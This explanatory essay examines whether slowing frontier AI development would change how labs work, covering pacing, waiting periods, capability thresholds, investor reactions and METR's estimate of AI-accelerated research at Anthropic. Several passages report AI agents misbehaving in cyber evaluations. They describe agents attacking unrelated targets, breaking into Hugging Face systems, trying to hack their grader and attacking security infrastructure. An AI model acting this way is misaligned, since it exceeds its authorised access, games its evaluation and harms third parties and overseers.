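# Would slowing AI development change how AI companies operate?

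## What a slowdown would consist of, and what could change inside a company

A slowdown of AI development is any deliberate reduction in how fast the most capable AI models (frontier models) improve, whether companies choose it or governments impose it. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for one in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, backed him. Many investors and suppliers replied that little would change. Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management compared the proposal to a car slowing from 200 miles an hour to 195, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026). Whether he is right depends a good deal on which part of the work slows, because a company that trains frontier models (a frontier lab) does several different kinds of work.

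### From experiment to customer

Work on a new model begins with experiments in which researchers try a change to the data, training method or model design in a small training run. They then use whatever works in a large run. Small runs can continue while a large one is on hold. When Anthropic postponed its next large run in November 2026, it continued smaller-scale research, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

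Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The lab feeds the model a very large body of data, and the model learns to predict each next piece of it, gaining most of its general knowledge in the process. UA.News describes this stage as the most expensive and the slowest. Frontier training in general needs a lot of hardware. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI built GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, with more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do the calculations), in its largest training run up to then. A model built on a new base cannot reach the later stages until pretraining ends, so starting pretraining late tends to delay them too.

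The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL). The lab gives the model tasks, scores its attempts, and adjusts it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many tasks involve running code or operating other software, so the model is acting on real computers before its training is finished. OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had long counted RL runs on frontier models among its riskiest work because a run can combine a very capable model with access to tools, sensitive systems and outside networks.

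Staff start using a new model before customers do, largely to write code and run research. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Code shipped is a loose measure of progress, but the increase shows how much the work has changed. A finished model can also speed up the experiments that lead to its successor. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and in its full form no human takes part. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it is working towards an automated AI researcher.

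Safety testing runs alongside these stages, with a final check before release. Testers measure what the model can do and whether it stays within its instructions. OpenAI sorts the results into levels under its own rulebook, the Preparedness Framework. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), a model counts as "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. In a separate test of conduct, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from a hacking evaluation and watched whether a model would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to do so in 56% of tests without its production safeguards, and Astra in none.

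A lab can release a model fully or partially. OpenAI planned to sell Astra widely while limiting its most advanced hacking functions to a group of testers. After release, the lab runs the model for customers, which is called inference and also requires chips. Invesco's *Are we slowing down AI progress?* splits demand for computing power into demand from improving models and demand from more people using them. A slowdown directly affects only the demand from improving models.

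### Where each kind of restraint acts

"Pacing" is the companies' own word for a slowdown that lowers the rate of progress without stopping it. Amodei wrote that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". A company that paces itself voluntarily can choose which step to slow. OpenAI held back RL runs in August 2026, and Anthropic moved the start of a pretraining run from November to January. The company also decides when the restraint ends. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects to this because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the run begin. Amodei's answer is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access to the company, who doesn't slow development but can check whether the company has.

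*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines pacing more narrowly, as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed. By that definition, a lab that hires more safety staff and tests for longer has not paced if it still reaches the same capability on the same day.

A release delay affects only one step, in which the lab withholds a finished model from customers. Mandatory testing usually applies at the same step, but an outsider decides whether the model can be released. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a version that Anthropic proposed in June 2026. Qualified third parties would test for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and a government agency could block a model or pull it from the market, roughly as aviation regulators do with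 aircraft. The rules would apply only to developers who train models with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

Lawmakers could require that test earlier. By November, Amodei wanted companies to assess risks before each new training run and before staff use a model internally, as well as before a sale. The timing of the test seems to matter at least as much as its strictness. A test before release can delay a product for months while research continues, whereas a test before internal use also delays researchers' access to the model.

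The waiting period applies to that same loop. For the first 14 days after training a new frontier model, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable, and it may lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Safety and security research is exempt, and Anthropic decides which research qualifies. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier lab to wait 60 to 90 days. Researchers can still use the previous model during the wait, so each wait delays their work by at most its own length, and by less if the old model is nearly as good. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes for argument's sake that the process has six generations of Claude, Anthropic's model, to run once self-improvement takes off. Six waits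 of 14 days would then add at most 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to about 12 to 18 months.

Capability thresholds tie progress to evidence instead of the calendar. When a model reaches a stated level of ability, the developer may go no further until it has shown that its safeguards are good enough. Amodei's version would block either training or deployment past the line, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a series of such lines on 30 November, and NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) gives the measure that they favour, alongside other evaluations: perplexity, or how badly a model predicts text. For a text of $N$ tokens (words or pieces of words) it is

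$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was on average as unsure as someone choosing among eight equally likely tokens, and lower is better. The number has the merit that a lab can compute it as soon as pretraining ends. It probably misses much of what RL adds afterwards, though, which is a good reason to want the other evaluations as well. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, took a gloomier view on ChinaTalk in September and argued that nobody can measure the frontier.

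Thresholds slow development unevenly. They cause no delay while models are below them, but work beyond a threshold may stop altogether once a model reaches it. If the safety evidence is ready by then, development can continue without delay.

A compute limit would cap the computation used in a single training run or in all of a lab's training combined. It would restrict pretraining, RL and the larger experiments, but not inference unless the limit counted every chip. Anthropic's June proposal used compute only to decide which developers the rules cover. The company expected to switch to capability-based criteria later, because the compute needed to build a dangerous model will likely fall. The same trend would make any fixed cap less restrictive each year, as researchers learned to get more out of the permitted compute.

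A pause is a complete but temporary stop to a stated activity, so its effect depends on which activity stops. OpenAI's two-week pause in August covered RL training on its latest models intended for deployment. A full pause would stop every step that makes frontier models more capable, but could leave existing products running. Häggström wants development to stop, which Amodei rejects as "both infeasible and undesirable" in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

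### Why a late release need not mean slower development

Suppose a lab finishes a model in March and holds it back until July. Its staff can use the model for code and experiments from March. The next pretraining run can start on schedule, and the chips that would have served the model to customers are free for research in the meantime. The public gets the model four months late, but the next one may be on time or even early. Li Jia, a professor at Singapore Management University, described a roughly similar outcome to CNA for *‘Trading chaos for reliability’*, saying that a slowdown would most likely mean a longer gap between building a model and releasing it, with more testing and less aggressive growth in training, and that "it does not mean the technology stops advancing".

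A release delay can also affect research. The lab forgoes revenue that would have paid for computing power, learns less about how the model behaves when customers use it, and may reassign researchers to fix whatever delayed the release. How much these effects matter depends on the length of the delay, and a delay of a few weeks probably doesn't matter much.

A pause in development can also threaten a release date, as happened when OpenAI stopped some work on Astra in early August, which Axios noted in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). An outsider who sees only a late product cannot tell whether the delay began with development or with the release. On-time releases also reveal little about whether development has slowed. Anthropic released new Claude models on 22 September and 9 November, around the time it was postponing pretraining for a later model,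 and any effect of that postponement on customers would not appear before 2027.

### Four effects to keep apart

People who argue about whether a slowdown would "change anything" often have different things in mind. They may mean daily work, which covers what a company's staff spend their time on and under what controls, or release dates, when customers get new models. They may also mean spending, which includes capital expenditure (money for long-lived assets such as chips, data centres and power supply) and the running costs of computing and staff. Or they may mean the pace of capabilities, which is how fast the best model improves, including models the company has not released.

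These can change separately, as they did during OpenAI's August pause. Engineers rebuilt the environments in which models run code, cut riskier jobs off from the internet, and added monitoring that used roughly 20% as much inference compute as the work it monitored. This changed daily work substantially and made each monitored run more expensive. Meanwhile, work on customer-facing products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The effect on the pace of capabilities is less clear. OpenAI spoke of delays to frontier research, but it published no figure for how much later any ability arrived.

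The pace of development is especially easy to confuse with spending. Analysts at Bernstein Research warned against assuming that slower development brings lower investment, according to Infobae's *Los llamados a frenar el desarrollo de la IA* (2026). But Gary Gardiner, a director at the cybersecurity distributor Exclusive Networks, told CNA that slower development could mean fewer new data centres.

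### July to November 2026

- Mid-July: OpenAI agents break into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation.
- 28 July: Over 1,200 lab employees ask Washington for tools to slow AI if that becomes necessary, per Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.
- 7 August: OpenAI announces that it has paused some work on Astra.
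- 18 August: OpenAI discloses its two-week RL pause; its largest RL run stays on hold until 28 August.
- 3 September: OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra.
- 12 September: Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier*.
- Late September: OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models.
- 29 September: President Trump and six technology chiefs sign the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence.
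- 19 November: Anthropic lists its shares, having raised $81 billion.
- 30 November: Amodei's second essay announces the delay to pretraining and the 14-day wait.

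## The case that little would change

Most of the investors and suppliers who answered Amodei in September expected the AI business to carry on much as before, but for different reasons, which people who repeat the view often conflate. Some doubt that the labs will slow at all. Others accept that the labs might slow but expect spending and sales to continue. A third view is that if governments write rules, the largest companies will absorb compliance as another operating cost. Only the first is a forecast of what the labs will do. The other two describe what would follow, and someone could accept both and still expect frontier research to slow a great deal.

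### Doubts that the labs will slow

Gene Munster doubts that AI companies would slow down much. He is managing partner of Deepwater, which invests in technology companies, and he stayed optimistic about AI shares after Amodei's essay. "There's no way these companies are going to measurably back off," he said, as Asianet Newsable reported, citing the technology race between the United States and China, and the prisoner's dilemma. He compared the proposal to a car slowing from 200 miles an hour to 195. Taken literally, that 2.5% cut would add about nine days to a year's progress, though he probably didn't intend the figures to be that precise.

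Suppose two companies, A and B, face a prisoner's dilemma, a standard model in game theory. Each chooses whether to slow down or keep racing, and neither can bind the other to a choice. The illustrative numbers below show how good each outcome is for each company, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

| | B slows | B keeps racing |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A keeps racing** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

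Suppose two AI companies, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race, and a higher number means a better outcome for the company. If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing too, but 4 by racing, because it takes the lead and some of B's customers. If B races, A gets 1 by slowing and 2 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both slowed. A promise to slow doesn't help, since each company gains by breaking it.

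There is some evidence that the labs face payoffs like these. Anthropic's revenue rose by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, after more than doubling in the second, according to The Business Times' *Investors temper Anthropic IPO valuation expectations over revenue growth slowdown*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi attributes much of the slowdown to customers disliking several Claude models while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. This is one commentator's explanation of one quarter, and he also mentions seasonal effects, but it fits the idea that falling slightly behind quickly hurts a lab's business. He also interprets Anthropic's share prospectus to mean that, apart from admitting embedded evaluators, the company won't act alone to limit the pace of frontier development.

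Anthropic described the problem of cheating in June. It said that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that the incentive to defect quietly is "enormous", as quoted in The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO*.

Gary Tan, a portfolio manager at Allspring Global Investments, raised a different doubt, telling Bloomberg that he wasn't sure the rest of the industry would "accept the current pecking order" (Burgess, Hsu and Yokoyama, 2026, *Anthropic's AI warning may weigh on chip stocks, but trade seen intact*). An equal slowdown tends to preserve each company's place. That suits the leader, but a company in fourth place may prefer to keep racing even if it were certain the others would slow.

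Doubters can also cite a post by Altman that Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?* reports. "When we talk about 'pacing', we do not mean 'stopping'," he wrote, adding that progress would continue to be rapid. But he also argued there that development should go more slowly than it could, because safety work and monitoring are expensive.

The conclusion of the prisoner's dilemma depends on the payoffs, and the table may understate what racing costs a company. David Sacks, a technology investor and formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote in an attack on Amodei's essay that the labs face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a seriously damaging cyberattack, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Suppose the numbers in the table are amounts, and $L$ is the expected cost of such a cyberattack to a company that races. Company A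 then compares $4 - L$ with 3 if B slows, and $2 - L$ with 1 if B races. If $L$ is greater than 1, A does better by slowing in both cases, without needing an agreement with B or trust in it. Sacks drew much the same conclusion, telling the labs to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

It is hard to say whether $L$ is that large. A lab counts only the damage to its own finances and reputation, and most of the harm from a very bad accident would fall on other people. So liability might justify some restraint, but not nearly as much as Amodei wants.

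The table also shows a single choice, while labs train one model after another. A company that sees its rival cheat can go back to racing with its next model, which makes cheating less attractive. This works only if companies can detect cheating, and embedded evaluators could help a good deal with that.

Munster made his forecast in September, and the labs' later actions are somewhat at odds with it. Anthropic delayed its pretraining run by at least six weeks without waiting for its rivals, which a company facing the payoffs in the table would never do. Six weeks is also several times the nine days that his figures imply for a year's work. But smaller experiments continued during the delay, so Anthropic probably lost less than six weeks of progress.

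### Spending and sales without faster models

Billy Leung, an investment strategist at the exchange-traded fund provider Global X, said that the chief executives' agreement "does not really change the money being spent on chips, power and infrastructure", as Burgess and colleagues report. He argues that AI companies have been spending heavily to build and now need to earn something from what they have built. They have longer to do so if adoption keeps growing while new capabilities arrive a little more slowly. A lab could, for example, sell each model for longer before it has to pay for the next.

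When CNBC asked Hock Tan, chief executive of the chip company Broadcom, whether the debate over slowing AI development had changed his long-term outlook for AI chips, he answered, "No, not in the least." He expects demand to last because customers are moving from training models to inference and commercial products, for which Broadcom can also sell chips.

Dan Ives, an analyst at the brokerage Wedbush Securities, called the debate "noise" compared with about $5 trillion of AI investment, according to ynet's *למה מי שבנה את טרייד ה-AI עכשיו מבקש להאט אותו* (2026), a broker-sponsored article in Hebrew. This is the weakest of the arguments. Companies plan to spend that much partly because they expect much better models, so the size of their plans can't show that they would keep to them if the models came late.

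Charu Chanana of Saxo Markets, a broker, expected projects already in development to protect the makers of memory, networking, cooling and power equipment. She also thought safeguards would create new business in cybersecurity and monitoring. George Kurtz, head of the security company CrowdStrike, has a stake in that business. He told CNBC that models capable of dangerous behaviour are already in circulation, so defences would still be needed even if the most advanced models stopped improving.

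Invesco, an asset manager, makes the fullest version of this case. It argues that current models are already useful enough to raise productivity, and that developers will keep distilling them (training cheaper models to imitate more expensive ones), so today's best abilities will cost less in a few months. Lower prices should bring in more users, who together will need more computing power. Invesco compares the September alarm with earlier scares over the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi K3, which also made investors doubt future demand for chips but then passed. It also saw no change in Anthropic's investment plans.

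Before Anthropic listed, some of its investors also said that slower releases wouldn't hurt near-term earnings, because demand for its current systems was strong, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Pushes Multi-Trillion-Dollar Market Debut To November*.

This seems right for a delay of a few weeks or months. Builders don't abandon half-finished data centres because one training run starts late, and a customer who uses a model to write software will keep paying for it. The case is much weaker over a longer period, as Invesco concedes. It doubts that the labs mean to slow down, and thinks that any pause may be "just a multi-week story". But it warns that if progress did slow for good, companies could have more computing power than they need, and the investment cycle would probably end early. Invesco is confident about spending largely because it doubts there will be a slowdown,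 so its note can't support the claim that spending would survive a real one.

Distillation, too, can lower prices only while cheap models are worse than expensive ones. If the best models stopped improving, distilled models would close most of that gap, and distillation would start to lower prices less. Engineers would still find other ways to make inference cheaper.

Much also depends on how labs divide their computing between training and serving customers. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Gavin Baker of Atreides Management, an investor who is optimistic about Anthropic, said in October that 75% of the company's compute spending went to training. He meant this as good news, since it suggests that serving customers is cheap, but it is a problem for Tan's argument. On Baker's figure, if Anthropic cut its training budget by a fifth, its total compute spending would fall by 15%.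 Spending on inference would have to rise by 60% to make up the difference, though it may well grow that fast.

Mark Mahaney, an analyst at the investment bank Evercore, warned that real cuts to research, hiring and capital expenditure at Anthropic and OpenAI would substantially shock financial markets, according to 凤凰网's *AI巨头们要减速，华尔街和特朗普都不答应* (2026). Hindustan Times' *AI Leaders Are Calling for a Slowdown* reports that on the first trading day after the essay, investors moved money out of chip makers and into the large companies that buy the chips. These investors evidently saw more risk to suppliers than Tan did.

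Nearly everyone who says that spending will continue would profit if others believed it. Fund managers earn fees on money that stays invested, brokers earn from trading, and Broadcom needs customers who keep ordering. They may still be right. Tan sees his customers' orders well before the public does, so his confidence is fair evidence about the next year or two of chip sales, but very little evidence about what researchers inside a lab can build in that time.

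### Rules as a running cost

The third argument concerns regulation. Many of the costs of complying with a rule are roughly fixed. A company pays much the same for compliance staff, audits, reports and security whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million.

If the rule cost each company $50 million a year, an invented figure, Anthropic would pay about 0.07% of its revenue, which was $16.8 billion in the third quarter, or about $67 billion a year at that rate. A competitor with $500 million in revenue would pay 10%, and a start-up with $20 million would owe two and a half times its revenue. The large company may also already have much of the necessary staff, which would make its extra cost even smaller.

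Investors can see such spending as protection. Some of Anthropic's venture backers said that adopting clear governance policies before going public would protect the company from later regulatory and operational liabilities.

A related charge is that pacing protects the companies that propose it. Jack Dorsey, chief executive of the payments company Block, supports independent evaluation of AI models but opposes limits that the leading labs negotiate among themselves. "Preserving a company's commercial advantage is not a safety objective," he wrote. Nikesh Arora, who runs the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks, called pacing "a ninja move" and suggested that it could be both a safety effort and a commercial strategy. Sacks spoke of regulatory capture, in which companies shape their industry's rules to suit themselves.

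Michael Burry, the investor known for foreseeing the American housing crash of 2008, went further and called the appeals for a slowdown self-serving, as Dnews' *Οικονομικά συμφέροντα πίσω από τις εκκλήσεις για φρένο στην AI;* reports. He argued that chatbots will never reach general intelligence, so there is nothing to slow. He also argued that a slowdown favours the companies already in the lead, and that talk of dangerous power is good publicity before a share listing. He suspected that executives might be presenting a slowdown they couldn't prevent as one they had chosen. Burry writes an investment newsletter, and suspicion of popular shares is a large part of his reputation.

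The charge has some merit, because Anthropic and OpenAI are ahead of most of their rivals and a cap on the rate of progress would help them stay there. But a company that wants a rule for selfish reasons may still have to obey it, so its motive is weak evidence about the rule's effect.

The thresholds in Anthropic's June proposal would exempt the start-up in the example, unless it had raised enough money to spend very heavily on research. The burden would fall hardest on a challenger just large enough for the rules to cover, which is also the sort of company most likely to threaten the leaders.

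Arora's prediction doesn't fit neatly with the charge that the labs are protecting themselves, either. He warned that coordination across the industry could lead to fragmented regulation, higher compliance costs and an advantage for open-source AI. If he is right about open source, the leading labs would have asked for rules that help their competitors. The charge also doesn't really support the view that little would change, because limits can protect the leaders only by holding somebody back. A market with fewer challengers might develop more slowly for years.

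A bigger difficulty is that rules can cause delays as well as expense. A company of Anthropic's size could easily afford a $50 million audit. It could also shorten some delays by hiring more testers or preparing its evidence early, but it couldn't shorten a fixed 90-day waiting period. Large companies would therefore probably absorb reporting duties, audits and new compliance offices with little effect on their research. But a rule that kept researchers from using a finished model for a fixed period would affect research even at a large company.

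### What outsiders would notice

CNA asked people in the industry and at universities what a slowdown would mean, and several expected ordinary users to notice little difference. Gary Gardiner of Exclusive Networks said that most people use only a small part of what AI can already do for them. Mia Liu, who founded the start-up NoraAI, thought that customers would gain because existing tools would become faster, cheaper and more consistent. She also expected small companies like hers to spend less time checking that each new model hadn't broken their products. Manu Kapur, director of the Singapore-ETH Centre, said that models were improving much faster than organisations could adopt them, and that a slowdown might even speed up the productive use of AI by giving people time to redesign their work.

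Jonathan Lee, who manages governance projects at the social enterprise Concordia AI, expected some visible changes, such as later releases of the strongest models, invitation-only access, and tighter limits on what AI agents may do alone. He too thought consumers might barely feel them, but he added that "the ones who will feel the slowdown the most are the AI labs".

These were informed guesses, since nobody had yet lived through a long slowdown. Still, Lee's remark exposes the main gap in the case that little would change. The people who make it are mostly investors, suppliers and customers, who judge by orders, sales and products. A customer who uses a tenth of what a model can do won't miss an improvement that arrives half a year late, but the delay could matter a great deal to a researcher who had planned to use the improved model to build the next one. If Kapur is right that adoption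 lags so far behind, a large change inside the labs could go unnoticed outside them for some time. The calm of customers and suppliers is therefore no evidence about the pace of research, though it is good evidence about sales in the near future.

Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, said he would believe in the slowdown if Anthropic postponed its share listing or announced six months without pretraining, according to 凤凰网's Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Both steps would be expensive, so they would be harder to fake than an essay.

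A postponed listing would still be poor evidence. It costs the company and its investors money, but researchers can train models just as fast at a private company. The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI* notes that OpenAI put off its listing while it continued its safety work. That decision alone did not change its training schedule. Companies also postpone listings for ordinary reasons. Anthropic moved its listing from October to November to show investors its third-quarter results, and a source told *The Wall Street Journal* that the company had set the new date before the debate began.

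Six months without pretraining is a much better measure because it concerns the work itself, but it is a severe test. A lab that stretched each development cycle from six months to eight would produce a quarter fewer model generations in a given period, yet it would never meet Luria's condition. Another lab could meet it and still make progress by applying more reinforcement learning to a model it had already pretrained.

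## The case that restraint would reshape timelines

Amodei believes that a lab's best model now does much of the work of improving the next one. If he is right, keeping researchers from using a new model would delay its successor and every model after that. Fairly modest restraint could therefore change timelines, the dates when people expect much more capable systems to arrive. The size of the change would depend on how much AI speeds up AI research.

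### The argument of the two essays

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He doesn't claim that AI already does this without people. In a passage of the second essay that Häggström quotes, he describes activities ranging from work models have done for years, such as writing code to filter data and making the calculations on chips more efficient, to full recursive self-improvement (RSI), which he thinks may be possible in the near future.

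Amodei then argues that safety work can't keep up. His main example is July's attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents went after targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The attack did little damage, but he worries about more capable agents that behave just as badly. He wrote that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of these agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He doesn't derive this worry from data.

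He then argues that extra time is more useful now than it was in 2023, when campaigners first asked for a pause. The 2023 models couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so studying them for signs of danger would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine. Amodei thinks that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if labs spent it on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend). According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would also use the time for testing, more careful operations and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model).

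Safety work probably falls behind when AI accelerates research, though nobody has measured by how much. If AI sped up safety research as much as everything else, safety would keep pace without a slowdown. AI does speed up some of it, since a model can write tests and search through logs of another model's behaviour. But people still have to understand the results and decide whether to trust them, and no model can make them think twice as fast. Some faults also appear only after a model has been in use for a while, and a lab under commercial pressure may give most of its AI labour to capabilities.

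According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei doesn't trust companies to fix this alone, because one company that ignored the standards could endanger the public. He wants the law to make compliance compulsory, as it is for aircraft and medicines. Until such laws pass, he wants companies to agree on voluntary standards.

Under the law he outlines, regulators could use the risk assessments before training, internal use and release to block any of those steps if the risk were unacceptable. The assessments would cover a model's alignment, its security and how well staff could monitor it. The law would also require the waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially.

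A halt has no fixed length, so it could gain far more time than the other measures, or none if no model ever triggered it. Amodei wants an agency to set the capability thresholds for a halt, but Diario TI notes that he proposes no values for them. The power to halt training may be the most important part of the proposal under the AI Futures Project's narrow definition of pacing, but nobody can yet estimate its effect.

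### How much AI speeds up AI research

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, tried to measure this at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on training compute, staff numbers, AI use and the test scores of unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

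The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. METR compared how fast the score had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

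A faster rate alone doesn't show that AI caused it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the explanation, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra speed, AI help alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast as before. METR also thought other causes probably mattered a good deal in late 2025.

One of them may be reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. The research institute Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures since 2023, apparently because of these models. Their scores rose about two to three times as fast as those of other models. METR's comparison period includes months before reasoning models arrived, which would make the earlier rate look slow and the later one fast. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*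 (2026) reports METR's own warning that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low.

The estimate also depends heavily on method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

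Anthropic's employees reported a much larger effect. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. For example, a researcher who writes an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for the chips to run it.

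Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to infer the effect from code instead. In July he argued that Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code implies that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. Suppose, for illustration, that output is proportional to $C^{a}R^{1-a}$, where $C$ is the amount of code, $R$ is everything else that goes into research, and $a$ measures how much code matters. Eight times as much code with the same $R$ then multiplies output by $8^a$, which is 2 if $a$ is one third. Kwa assumes that each line is as useful as before, but AI may well write longer code than people do. Others at METR disagreed with him. Claude had checked his mathematics, but nobody besides Kwa had.

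Anthropic's public statements were more cautious than METR's. In August, Anthropic's public risk report described the speedup from AI as significant but less than a doubling, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). The private version had a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times, according to Mowshowitz.

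The gap between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in such estimates, but it matters more for what the public could learn about risk. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

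Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check. He said that publishing the causes of the speedup would help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That worry is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying heavily on METR's judgement. METR does at least state the limits of its work, and McCandlish said that many of its conclusions matched his own.

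There is fairly good evidence that AI speeds up research at Anthropic, but much weaker evidence that it doubles the speed, and METR's estimate covers only one company. Most of the difference between the 1.7 in Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5 and METR's 1.9 came from unreleased models, so outsiders who judge by released products probably underestimate the acceleration.

METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Mowshowitz goes further and calculates that a naive extrapolation puts full RSI less than a year away. He also notes that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. These underestimates are a reason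 to take fast forecasts seriously, but they don't make a naive extrapolation reliable.

### What a waiting period costs

Suppose that a new model makes research $g$ times as fast as its predecessor did, and that the lab must wait $D$ days before using it to improve later models. Researchers carry on with the old model and do $D$ days of work at the old speed. With the new model, they would have needed only $D/g$ days for the same work. The wait therefore loses

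$$D - \frac{D}{g} = D\left(1 - \frac{1}{g}\right)$$

days. A complete halt of the same length loses all $D$ days, because nobody does any of the work.

Suppose also that the lab would otherwise finish a new model every 120 days. If $g$ is 1.25, the lab loses 2.8 days from a 14-day wait and 18 days from a 90-day wait. If $g$ is 2, it loses 7 and 45 days. Losing 45 days lengthens a cycle from 120 days to 165, which slows progress by about 27%. The table gives the days lost per cycle, with the reduction in pace in brackets.

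| Speed of research with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times as fast | 2.8 (2%) | 12 (9%) | 18 (13%) |
| 1.5 times as fast | 4.7 (4%) | 20 (14%) | 30 (20%) |
| 2 times as fast | 7 (6%) | 30 (20%) | 45 (27%) |
| 4 times as fast | 10.5 (8%) | 45 (27%) | 67.5 (36%) |
| Complete halt, for comparison | 14 (10%) | 60 (33%) | 90 (43%) |

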